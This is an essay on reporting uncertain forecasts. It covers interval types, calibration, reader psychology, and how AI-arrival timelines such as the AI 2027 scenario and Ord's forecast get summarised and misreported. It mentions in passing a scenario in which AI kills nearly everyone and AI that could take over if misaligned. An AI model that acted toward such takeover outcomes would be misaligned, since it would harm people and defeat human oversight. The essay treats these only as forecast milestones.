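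When a forecaster's ranges are all too narrow by the same factor, 90 percent ranges reveal it better than 50 percent ranges, even though 20 well-calibrated ranges should produce only two misses at 90 percent and ten at 50 percent. Suppose the ranges are too narrow by a factor of 1.5 and errors follow a normal curve. The 50 percent ranges then contain 35 percent of outcomes and the 90 percent ranges contain 73 percent. The four-miss rule for 90 percent ranges would catch this forecaster 84 percent of the time. For 50 percent ranges, a rule with the same 13 percent rate of false alarms requires 13 misses and would catch the forecaster only 61 percent of the time.

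If misses are independent, the standard error of the hit rate for calibrated 90 percent ranges is 6.7 percentage points with 20 questions and just under one point with 1,000. The 11-point shortfall of the best model in QuantSightBench is therefore far too large to be chance. But twenty forecasts about the same technology could all miss because of a single surprise, and would then provide little more evidence than one forecast.

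A range's total hit rate can also look right when both ends are wrong, because errors in the two tails can cancel. In *Measures of Central Tendency for an Asymmetric Distribution, and Confidence Intervals*, Harrell (2025) criticises statisticians who check only total coverage for this reason, using the example of standard 95 percent confidence intervals for the mean of highly skewed data. Even with 50,000 observations, the true mean fell below the interval 1.8 percent of the time and above it 4.1 percent, when each figure should have been 2.5 percent. The total of 5.9 percent is close to the intended 5 percent, but the risk of the true mean being above the interval was more than 60 percent greater than stated.

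In the lognormal example, the 80 percent equal-tailed and highest-density intervals should each miss 20 times in 100, but nearly all of the highest-density interval's misses should be late. A referee who recorded only the total could not tell which rule the forecaster had used, or notice that ranges described as equal-tailed regularly ended too soon. Counting early and late misses separately leaves fewer in each group. Twenty calibrated 90 percent equal-tailed ranges should produce one early miss and one late miss on average, and there is a 36 percent chance of no early misses.

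When forecasts are of dates, early misses come to light years before late ones. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 calibrated, independent forecasts like the lognormal example. After ten years, about 59 of the events will have happened, about ten of them before the 80 percent equal-tailed interval begins at 2.2 years and 49 inside it. The resolved forecasts will have a hit rate of 83 percent, but every miss will be early, which could wrongly suggest that the forecaster's dates are too late. The referee can avoid this error by including the unresolved forecasts when checking the lower limit. About ten of all 100 events will have happened before that limit, which is the share the 10th percentile implies. The referee can't check the upper limit in the same way until year 28.8.

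## What readers take a range to mean

A reader who sees only a range has to guess where the forecast is centred, and the obvious guess is the midpoint. For a skewed forecast, the midpoint can be years from the median, and it changes with the kind of range and its coverage level. Psychologists have tested how people read ranges, mostly with forecasts of floods, weather and climate. None of the experiments below directly compares equal-tailed with highest-density intervals, so we have to infer how that choice affects readers from how they treat ranges in general.

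### Where the midpoint falls

The lognormal example has a mode of 2.9 years and a median of 8. The midpoints of its ranges are as follows.

| Range | Ends (years) | Midpoint (years) | Chance of the event by the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent equal-tailed | 4.1 to 15.7 | 9.9 | 58% |
| 80 percent equal-tailed | 2.2 to 28.8 | 15.5 | 75% |
| 90 percent equal-tailed | 1.5 to 41.4 | 21.5 | 84% |
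| 50 percent highest-density | 1.0 to 8.4 | 4.7 | 30% |
| 80 percent highest-density | 0.5 to 18.7 | 9.6 | 57% |
| 90 percent highest-density | 0.3 to 28.9 | 14.6 | 73% |

Switching from the 80 percent equal-tailed interval to the 80 percent highest-density interval moves the midpoint about six years earlier. Raising the equal-tailed interval's coverage from 80 to 90 percent moves its midpoint six years later, so the coverage level can affect the midpoint as much as the type of interval does.

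All six ranges run from m/r to m × r, where m is the median for the equal-tailed intervals and the mode for the highest-density ones. Their midpoint is therefore

m × (r + 1/r)/2.

For the 80 percent equal-tailed interval, r is 3.60 and the midpoint is 1.94 times the median. Higher coverage makes r larger and puts the midpoint further above the median.

The geometric midpoint, the square root of the product of the two ends, is always m. A reader who thought in ratios would recover the median from an equal-tailed interval and the mode from a highest-density one. But this works only when the interval is given as a waiting time. If the forecaster counts from the beginning of 2026 and publishes calendar dates, the 80 percent equal-tailed interval runs from 2028.2 to 2054.8. The arithmetic and geometric midpoints then both fall in 2041, whereas the median is 2034.

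Although the median and the equal-tailed interval come from the same rule, the midpoint of the 80 percent highest-density interval is closer to the median here. This also holds for the narrower forecast, with a log standard deviation of 0.5, where the midpoints are 7.9 years for the highest-density interval and 9.7 for the equal-tailed one. This is largely luck, because two errors cancel. The highest-density interval is built around the mode, which lies below the median, but its long upper side raises the midpoint. For the wider forecast at 50 percent coverage, the upper side doesn't raise the midpoint enough, leaving it at 4.7 years, well below the median.

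If a forecast has two peaks, the midpoint of its interval can be a date that the forecaster considers very unlikely. In the earlier forecast that combined scenarios around 2030 and 2050, the midpoint of the 80 percent equal-tailed interval is 2040.6, where the density is only 0.25 percent per year.

### Whether readers choose the midpoint

In one of the five experiments in *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) told 195 students in northern Norway that experts expected a lake to rise by 20 to 60 cm. The students wrote down the rise they thought one of the experts would call most likely. Half wrote 40 cm, the midpoint, but the average was 34.5 cm because the other students favoured 20 or 30 cm over values in the upper part of the range.

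If readers chose a point the same share of the way along the example's 80 percent equal-tailed interval, their estimate would be about 12 years, still four years later than the median. This is only a rough guide because the students saw no coverage level, had no reason to think the forecast was skewed, and may have had their own ideas about how lakes rise.

The obvious remedy is to state the median alongside the range. A reader who sees "8 years, with an 80 percent range of 2.2 to 28.8" doesn't have to guess the centre and can see that the upper end is much further from it than the lower end. Some indirect evidence suggests that a stated centre helps. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports that including a best estimate made people more likely to think the values in a range were roughly normally distributed. That is the right reading for many forecasts but not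 for skewed ones. A reader who applied it here could take 8 years as the most likely date or give too little weight to late dates.

### The shape readers assume inside a range

Across three studies, Dieckmann and colleagues found that people imagined very different distributions behind the same kind of range. More numerate people were more likely to imagine a roughly normal one. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) describes a similar result from Tak and colleagues, who showed people several graphs of an interval. Most people inferred a roughly normal distribution from every graph, but the answers of less numerate people suggested a flatter one.

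Rinne and Mazzocco found the opposite pattern for numeracy in their rainfall study. They fitted each student's answers with a normal curve, a flat distribution, and a more sharply peaked curve with heavy tails. The flat distribution fitted best for 32 of the 194 students after a 60 percent range and for 94 after a 95 percent range. After the 95 percent range, it fitted best for 52 percent of the group with the highest mathematics scores and 35 percent of the group with the lowest.

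One explanation is that numerate students scaled the probability in proportion to the width of the range. The 95 percent range extended 12 inches either side of the average, so halving both numbers would give a 47.5 percent chance of rainfall within 6 inches of the average. The correct figure is about 68 percent, and the students whose answers suggested a flat distribution gave about 48 percent on average. The researchers had asked for quick, intuitive answers, which may have encouraged this shortcut. They fitted each shape to only three answers, so some of the classifications are uncertain.

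For a skewed forecast, normal and flat readings lead to similar mistakes near the centre. A reader who assumes that the example's 80 percent equal-tailed interval describes a normal curve centred on 15.5 years would put the chance of the event within ten years at just under 30 percent. A reader who spreads the 80 percent evenly over the range and puts 10 percent before it would say 33 percent. The forecast gives 59 percent. The £30,000 waiver breaks even for the firm with the ten-year lease at a 30 percent chance, so the firm would turn it down if it assumed a normal curve, even though its expected charge for leaving early is £59,000.

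The same two readings of the 80 percent highest-density interval, 0.5 to 18.7 years, both give a 52 percent chance within ten years, which is much closer to 59 percent. However, a reader who assumed a normal curve would put the chance of waiting longer than 28.8 years at about 0.3 percent, when it is 10 percent. With the equal-tailed interval, the same reader would get that tail exactly right. So a reader who assumes symmetry does better with the highest-density interval when the deadline is near the median, and much better with the equal-tailed interval when the deadline is late.

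Readers may also assume a distribution that suits them. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motivations and worldviews affected the distribution they saw behind an ambiguous range, even after the researchers accounted for numeracy and fluid intelligence. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes this effect for a range of global warming. People who accepted climate change more readily tended to see either a normal distribution or one in which higher values were more likely. Those who accepted it less tended to see a flat distribution or one that favoured lower values.

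Readers can similarly interpret a range of dates for a disputed event by putting most of the probability at whichever end they already expected. But the bias was weaker when Dieckmann and colleagues made the correct interpretation clear. In the 2015 studies, simple graphs also reduced the differences between readers. Both results support telling readers where the probability lies instead of leaving them to infer it from two dates.

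### Wide ranges and apparent confidence

People often take a wide range as a sign that the forecaster knows little, even though a wide range is more likely to contain the outcome. *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals*, by Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, reports five experiments in which 923 people saw pairs of climate forecasts from fictional teams. One team might predict warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and the other 2.2 to 5.4°C. Participants mostly said that the narrower range conveyed more certainty. When asked which forecast was more certain to be correct, only about 40 percent chose the wide one, although it must be correct whenever the narrow one is.

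In a sixth experiment, the researchers explained both ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo. The students found it more intuitive to link wide ranges with uncertainty than with being right, but the average difference was only 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, which suggests that many saw sense in both.

Stating the coverage level seems to change which forecaster readers judge to be more certain. In an experiment without percentages, Teigen and colleagues found that 88 percent of participants thought a geologist who gave a narrow range was more certain than one who gave a wide range. In another experiment, which gave the narrow range a 50 percent probability and the wide range 90 percent, 87 percent thought the geologist with the wide range was more certain. The first experiment was about lava and the second about a flood, so the percentages were not the only difference, but the reversal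 is large.

A highest-density interval is shorter than an equal-tailed one, so it could make a forecaster look more confident even though the forecast hasn't changed. Printing "80 percent" beside both intervals would not help readers the way "50 percent" and "90 percent" helped them compare the geologists, because the two labels would be identical.

Løhre and colleagues suggest giving both a narrow range and a wide one, to satisfy readers who want precision and readers who want a high chance of the forecast being right. They acknowledge that a second range complicates the message. Replacing a range with a single number may not earn more trust. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes studies of weather and climate forecasts in which people trusted single-number predictions less than intervals.

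### Outcomes just outside the range

Once the outcome is known, people tend to judge a range right or wrong by whether it contains the outcome. In the flood experiment, the first geologist gave a 50 percent probability that the water would extend 4 to 7 km, and the second gave a 90 percent probability of 2 to 9 km. Both ranges could have come from the same forecast distribution. Teigen and colleagues then told each of the 248 participants that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), participants rated the wide range 6.1 on average and the narrow one 3.2. A 50 percent range should miss the outcome half the time, so a single miss is little evidence against it.

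Where the outcome fell inside the range had little effect on readers' ratings. In another experiment, 180 students judged a prediction that a lake would most likely rise by 20 to 60 cm. Their accuracy ratings were similar whether the lake rose by 40, 50 or 60 cm, but fell sharply at 70 cm. Ratings of the forecaster's expertise and trustworthiness followed the same pattern. Accuracy ratings for a second forecaster, who had predicted 40 cm without a range, fell steadily as the outcome moved away from 40 cm.

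In another experiment, students rated a forecast whose range contained the outcome as more correct than one whose range missed it, even though the second forecast had the closer central estimate. Some students read that lava would most likely extend 25 km, with a range of 10 to 50 km. Others read a forecast of 35 km, with a range of 20 to 40 km. The lava then reached 45 km, so the most likely values were off by 20 km and 10 km. Telling half of the students that the ranges had probabilities of 90 and 70 percent made no detectable difference.

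If readers judge date ranges the same way, the choice of rule determines which outcomes they count against the forecaster. In the lognormal example, about 20 percent of the probability lies inside one of the two 80 percent ranges but outside the other. Half of it is between 0.5 and 2.2 years, which only the highest-density interval covers, and half is between 18.7 and 28.8 years, which only the equal-tailed interval covers. If the event happened in year 25, readers would judge the same forecast right or wrong depending on which range the forecaster had published.

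Over many forecasts, neither rule has an advantage, since both ranges contain the outcome 80 percent of the time. But early outcomes are known first, so a forecaster who used highest-density intervals would look better for the first couple of decades. A wider range with a higher coverage level would look better throughout, which gives forecasters who care about their reputation a reason to publish one.

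Readers do not always favor wider ranges, though. In a study by Yaniv and Foster, which Teigen and colleagues discuss, participants learned that the air distance between Chicago and New York is 713 miles. Ninety percent preferred an estimate of 730 to 780 miles, which excludes the true distance, to one of 700 to 1,500 miles, which includes it but is not very informative. The study asked which estimate people preferred, not which was more accurate. The wide range also spanned 800 miles, while the narrow one missed by only 17. Readers might react the same way to a date range that spans a century.

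### How readers take a single limit

Readers can take a single limit as a hint about what the speaker thinks, as well as a statement of the numbers. In *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*, Hohle and Teigen (2018) report three experiments on climate forecasts that gave only a lower or an upper limit for a probability. "Over" drew people's attention to reasons why the event might happen, and "under" to reasons why it might not. In Teigen's example, a glacier could shrink to half its size. People who read that the chance was "over 30%" mostly suggested reasons for it to melt, while those who read "under 50%" mostly suggested reasons for the melting to slow down, even though a 40% chance fits both descriptions.

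The same effect could change how people interpret the probability that an event happens by a given date. In the lognormal example, the event is both "more than 50 percent likely within ten years" and "less than 60 percent likely within ten years." The first phrasing would probably lead readers to think about why the event might come soon, and the second about what might delay it. Stating the exact figure, 59 percent, avoids the problem.

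Limits on the quantity itself may also pull the reader's central estimate towards them. Teigen argues that someone who hears that the temperature will rise by "at least 1.5 degrees" will expect a figure fairly close to that, such as 1.7, because a speaker who expected much more would have named a higher limit. By that reasoning, a reader told that the event will take "at least 2.2 years" might expect it in about three, and one told "at most 28.8 years" might expect it in the mid-twenties. Both limits are correct 90 percent bounds on a forecast with a median of 8 years. The argument rests on general rules of conversation and assumes that the speaker is free to choose the limit. It may be weaker when the forecaster states the limit's probability.

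Readers can take a limit as a sign of a trend, too. According to Teigen, people who hear that tomorrow's temperature will be above a certain figure expect it to be warmer than today. They also think experts are more consistent when two successive estimates both use "more than" than when the second switches to "less than", which suggests a change of mind. A forecaster who publishes updates should therefore keep the same wording, or readers may see a reversal when the numbers have hardly changed.

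Replacing the percentage with a word creates a further problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66 percent, which is a one-sided bound. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes a study in which laypeople in 24 countries took such expressions in the panel's reports to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. "Likely by 2050" could therefore sound less confident than the forecaster meant.

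### The case for showing the whole distribution

Many of these misreadings happen because readers have to reconstruct a distribution from one or two numbers. A graph of the whole distribution removes that step, but it can cause other misunderstandings, depending on the kind of graph.

A simple graph of a range can mislead readers more than text does. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) reports three experiments in which people used temperature forecasts to make estimates and decide on precautions. People who received an interval with a stated probability were more decisive than those who received a single temperature, and better at spotting unreliable forecasts. But when the interval was shown as a graphic, some people mistook its ends for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. Almost nobody made that mistake with text alone,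 and the graphics had no offsetting advantage.

Readers might make a similar mistake with a bar drawn across a calendar. Bars on a timeline usually show how long something lasts, so a reader could take a bar from 2028 to 2055 to mean a gradual change over those years. The forecaster means a single event whose date is uncertain. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* warns that few studies could detect this kind of error, because in most of them researchers tell participants in advance that the graph shows uncertainty.

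Displays of the full distribution show what a bar leaves out. In *Graphical communication of uncertain quantities to non-technical people*, Ibrekk and Morgan (1987) tested nine displays on well-educated people with little or no technical training. Different displays worked best for different questions. The cumulative curve on its own badly misled some people about the mean, and a rusty knowledge of statistics did not help. Ibrekk and Morgan recommended drawing the cumulative curve directly above the density curve, on the same horizontal scale, with the mean marked on both.

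For a skewed forecast of a date, the median would be a better mark than the mean, which is about five years later in the lognormal example. Readers can find the median on an unmarked cumulative curve at the point where the curve crosses 50 percent. The density curve shows more clearly than the cumulative curve whether there is more than one peak. But the position of its peak depends on the scale, so readers should not take the peak alone as the central forecast.

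A dotplot replaces the curve with dots that readers can count. A forecaster could divide the distribution into 20 equally probable slices and draw one dot at the middle percentile of each, so that every dot stands for a 5 percent chance. For the lognormal example, 12 of the 20 dots fall within ten years, which gives 60 percent, close to the exact 59 percent. Two dots fall beyond 28.8 years, at about 34 and 57 years. Readers can see the long tail without judging the area under a thin strip of curve.

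*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes an experiment in which Fernandes and colleagues (2018) tested such displays by having participants decide when to be at a bus stop. Some participants saw a single predicted arrival time, some read a sentence giving the chance that the bus would arrive after a certain time, and others saw one of five graphs of the possible arrival times. Participants with information about uncertainty made better decisions than those with a single time. Cumulative curves and dotplots led to the best decisions overall, though the sentence did about as well at some probability levels.

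This evidence is especially relevant to forecasts of dates, because the passenger has to choose one time under uncertainty, much as the manufacturer had to decide when a production line should be ready. But the stakes and the time horizon are very different. Passengers wait minutes and can learn from many buses, while someone planning for a new technology may see only one outcome, decades later.

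The same article describes other comparisons with less clear-cut results. When Greis and colleagues asked people to combine conflicting sensor readings, those who saw dotplots or density curves gave more appropriate weight to the reliable sensors than those who saw only confidence intervals. But when Mulder and colleagues compared three kinds of graph with plain numbers in a decision about shipping through ice, they found no consistent differences in people's decisions or best guesses. One of the graphs, which drew many possible outcomes as separate lines, made the forecast look more uncertain than the others did. In *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) call the question of how to convey uncertainty to non-scientists under-researched.

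The practical objection to publishing only a distribution is that people repeat forecasts in headlines, news stories and conversation, where there is no room for a graph. If the forecaster does not choose a number, a journalist will. Six of the seven articles in which Adamczewski found a date gave only the earlier one. A forecaster can reduce that risk by putting a sentence above the graph, such as "an even chance within 8 years, and an 80 percent chance of between 2.2 and 28.8 years".

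That sentence gives readers the median, so they don't need to work out a midpoint. Some might still shift their estimate towards 15 years, or take 8 years as the most likely date. Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen groups the equal-tailed or the highest-density interval, with or without the median, and asking each group for the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

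## How the choice changes published AI timelines

Many forecasts of advanced AI have a long tail of late dates, yet news reports often reduce them to a single year. In early 2026, one forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, could have been reported in a headline as 2028, 2030, "before 2037" or "between 2027 and the 2050s". The project's best-known publication, the scenario *AI 2027*, had already caused similar confusion.

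### One forecast, several headlines

In *Broad timelines* (March 2026), Oxford researcher Toby Ord describes Kokotajlo's forecast of when an AI system will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance that such a system would exist by then. The median is 2030, and the 80 percent equal-tailed interval runs from 2027 to sometime after 2050.

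Ord also divides the probability by US presidential term. The current term, which ends in January 2029, has 28 percent. The next has 35 percent, the one after that has 13 percent, and all later terms together have the remaining 24 percent. So 76 percent of the probability lies before January 2037, just under eleven years after Ord wrote. The shortest 76 percent interval is therefore less than eleven years long, while the 80 percent equal-tailed interval is at least 23 years long.

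The four extra percentage points of coverage explain only a small part of the gap. To compare the two rules at the same coverage, we need percentiles between January 2037 and the 90th percentile, which Ord puts about 25 years away, in roughly 2051. If the event has the same chance of happening each year between those dates, given that it hasn't happened yet, the 80th percentile is about 2040 and the 88th about 2048. At 76 percent coverage, the equal-tailed interval would run from 2027 to about 2048 and be nearly twice as long as the shortest interval. At 80 percent, the shortest interval would be at most about 14 years long and the equal-tailed one about 24.

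| Possible headline | Rule behind it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Most likely in 2028" | Mode | At least an 83 percent chance of another year |
| "As likely as not by the end of 2030" | Median | How much earlier or later it could be |
| "Most likely in the next presidential term" | Most probable four-year block | A 65 percent chance of another term |
| "A 76 percent chance by January 2037" | One-sided bound, close to the shortest 76 percent interval | A 24 percent chance of a later date |
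| "80 percent range: 2027 to after 2050" | Equal-tailed interval | A 10 percent chance on each side |

The 83 percent in the first row follows from Ord's other figures. The 10th percentile falls in 2027, so at least 10 percent of the probability comes before 2028. Since 27 percent comes by the end of 2028, that year has at most 17 percent, which leaves at least 83 percent outside it.

The next presidential term is the most probable one, even though the most probable single year falls in the current term. Less than three years of the current term remained when Ord wrote, so its 28 percent averages nearly 10 percent per year. The next term averages just under 9 percent per year but lasts a full four years. A journalist could truthfully report either "most likely under this president" or "most likely under the next", depending on whether they counted in years or in terms.

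The upper end of the equal-tailed range is also much less stable than the median. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), written at the end of December, Kokotajlo gave roughly a 6 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would still not exist in 2050. The forecast Ord describes came a few weeks later. If both forecasts refer to the same milestone, a shift of a few percentage points moved Kokotajlo's 90th percentile from before 2050 to after it, while his median was still around 2030.

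### The AI 2027 scenario and its coverage

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a detailed story in which AI takes over most coding at a leading American company in early 2027, passes human level in the middle of that year and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. The story then splits into two endings, and in the one the team considered more likely, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

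When the team started the first draft of AI 2027 in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a 20 percent chance of progress at least that fast, or the 20th percentile on a scale of dates.

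In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that its experts had delayed their predictions. The next month the project published a correction that named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. The project accused some of them of implying that its team had been confident in a 2027 arrival date. It also distinguished three figures that a reader might call the "predicted date": the modal year, the median arrival date, and the arrival date with median parameters, which the model produces in a single run with every input set to its median.

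Running a model once with every input at its median can give a date far from the median forecast. Suppose an event requires two independent technologies, and the forecast for each is the lognormal example, with a median of 8 years. A single run at the medians gives 8 years, but the chance that both technologies are ready by then is only 25 percent, and the median wait for the pair is 13.8 years. To find that median, the forecaster has to draw many combinations of inputs and take the median of the results.

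According to the correction, four of the newspapers compared the old modal year with the new model's output at median parameters. The same four treated the default date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although it came from Lifland's parameters. The Washington Post also compared Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median. The table below shows how much the delay depends on the figures chosen. It treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as the project does in its own history of these forecasts.

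| Comparison | April 2025 | December 2025 to January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode with his mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median with his median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's mode with his median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Lifland's median with his median | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Old model with new model, both at Lifland's median parameters | January 2027 or September 2028 | December 2031 | 3 to 5 years |

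The first four rows are for AGI, and the last is for an earlier milestone, AI that can outperform a company's best programmers. The old model has two dates because the team ran it with two assumptions about how quickly AI was improving.

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. The project's own announcement even said that the new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. But that figure came from the model and concerned a narrower milestone than AGI, for which Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two and a half years. The project accepted that the mistake was easy to make, because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. In a comment on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the team said it had written to every publication;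 one replied, denying that its article contained any error.

Much of the delay soon disappeared. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both men's medians for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median was then around mid-2029, only about a year later than it had been when *AI 2027* came out.

Even comparing two modes can mislead, because the mode moves when a forecaster becomes more or less certain. If the lognormal example's log standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, the median stays at 8 years but the mode rises from 2.9 to 6.2 years. Anyone reporting the mode would announce a delay of more than three years, when the forecaster had only become more confident.

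### Whether the modal year was a fair choice

A story needs particular dates, so its writers can't set it in an 80 percent range. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that they tried to write what they considered most likely on the most important points, including the timeline. All of them saw 2027 as close to the most probable year for AI to automate all human work, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. One team member has also defended using the mode in general, provided that it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and that the writers say openly that they are using it.

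Lifland himself points out that choosing the most likely outcome at every step produces a story that is calmer than a typical one. If a dramatic event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a story built this way will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52 percent.

A chip shortage, a failed training run or a new law could each delay progress. Each might be unlikely in a given month, but a forecaster who allows for all of them will have a median later than the date in the scenario. Some defenders of the scenario make this point in its favour. Someone who expects a project to take six months might still write a four-month step-by-step plan, because the plan leaves out unexpected problems. The shorter plan is easier for others to check and criticise.

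Critics reply that if some delay should be expected, "roughly as expected" means between 2028 and 2031, and 2027 is the case in which nothing goes wrong. They would have preferred a scenario set in 2029 or 2030. They also worry about what the public will conclude if 2027 passes uneventfully. Ord shares this concern and expects some people to dismiss the forecasters, because many people heard about the scenario and many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction.

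Others think it prudent to warn people about a serious danger that could come sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50 percent. This is a good reason to publish an early date, but it supports a low percentile more than the mode. A low percentile, such as "a one-in-five chance by this date", tells readers how likely the early outcome is. The mode doesn't, because its percentile varies with the distribution: it is the 16th in the lognormal example and the 31st in the narrower version.

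The mode was a reasonable year to set the story in, but the title caused trouble because most people saw it without the explanation. A subtitle giving Kokotajlo's median of 2028 would have been easy to add, and journalists would then have had the right figure to compare with the next update.

### Ord's case for a range

Ord argues that no single year adequately summarises a forecast like Kokotajlo's. The peak is the curve's only distinctive feature, but the event will probably not have happened by then. The median is usually a better choice, but in March 2026 it was "four years", which almost everyone would hear as roughly three to five. That would hide a 10 percent chance of less than one year and a 10 percent chance of more than 25. Ord adds that academics may mean the median when they name a year, but most people treat it as the date after which they can complain if nothing has happened.

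Ord also thinks that relying on a single year leads to poor plans. Someone who planned only for the next presidential term, because it has the highest probability, would be unprepared if AI arrived earlier and would miss opportunities if it arrived later. He therefore recommends the 80 percent interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, as a decent way to express which dates a forecaster finds credible.

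His own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. The median is 2038, which he repeated in July 2026, and the 80 percent range is 3 to 100 years, or about 2029 to 2126. The nine years before the median hold 40 percent of the probability, the same as the 88 years after it. A reader who took the midpoint of the range as the central estimate would get about 2077, nearly four decades after the median.

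An obvious objection to "3 to 100 years" is that people will hear it as an admission of ignorance. Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's distribution to a smart policymaker, who concludes that the forecaster has "no idea when it will happen" and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord calls this a pretty good summary, though he says it understates how much information the distribution contains. The experiments in the previous section suggest that he should worry more about this objection, since readers often take a wide range as a sign that the forecaster knows little.

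Ord worries that officials who hear that experts can't settle the date may feel free to assume whichever one is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because the uncertainty will probably last until there is only time for a hasty response.

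The mayor, like the firm with the ten-year lease, has a deadline and needs the probability of the event by then. Ord also relies on such probabilities in his decisions. In considering whether to write another book, he estimates that it would need about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book would probably be in time. He could not have concluded this from the range of 3 to 100 years, which only implies that the chance by year five is between 10 and 90 percent.

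Ord argues convincingly against giving a single year, but his examples suggest publishing a wide range with other figures. The median would show readers that half the probability falls in the first 12 years. Probabilities of arrival by one or two dates, such as his figures for each presidential term, would help people who have to make plans.

### What forecasters currently report

The AI Futures Project now updates its forecasts every few months. Its clearest recent medians are for the arrival of an "automated coder", when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

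Lifland had published a fuller summary in December 2025, with a 10th percentile in mid-2027, a median in mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The range extends five years below the median and more than 52 years above it. His model had given a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062, but he moved both later, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. This added about a year and a half to the median and 23 years to the 90th percentile, so a reader who followed only the range would think he had changed his mind far more than he had.

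In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. The model's probabilities for those dates were 70 percent and nearly 90 percent, which he thought too confident.

In the August update, the project also clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from, for example, government intervention. It admitted that it had been unclear about this before, and that some of its forecasters had already been making the assumption. Since such slowdowns would delay the milestones, the true chance of reaching one by any date should be no higher than the published chance, and a planner should treat the medians as early estimates. Any report of these dates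 should therefore state the assumption, as with the expert panel's dates discussed earlier.

The update gives another date, mid-2027, that journalists could easily misread. The project estimates that events have moved at about 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, and that continuing at 75 percent would bring an automated coder in mid-2027. The date extrapolates a single trend and has no probability attached. Kokotajlo uses it as one piece of evidence for his forecast, which is a full distribution.

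Other sources report different summaries of different milestones. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combination of forecasts from the forecasting website Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold that gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030. The research group Epoch AI collected leading forecasts of transformative AI as cumulative curves, and Ord notes that every curve took at least 50 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. That collection dates from 2023, so its medians are out of date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives about a 6 percent chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027, but that figure is almost no help in estimating the median.

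The researcher Ege Erdil is known for longer AI timelines. *Broad timelines* gives his median for the full automation of remote work as 2045. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert.

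| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Published figures | Type of summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Median |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Median |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Mid-2027 to 2085, median mid-2032 | 80 percent equal-tailed interval |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder, at the fastest feasible pace | 60 percent by January 2030, 80 percent by January 2035 | Probabilities by a date |
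| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over and doubles the rate of progress | 3 to 100 years, median 2038 | 80 percent equal-tailed interval |
| Metaculus and Manifold, December 2025 | AGI | 50 percent by 2030 | Probability by a date |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Agreement that AGI exists, assuming it comes before 2100 | 2039 to 2065, median 2050 | 50 percent equal-tailed interval |
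| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 20 percent before 2029 | Probability by a date |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Median |

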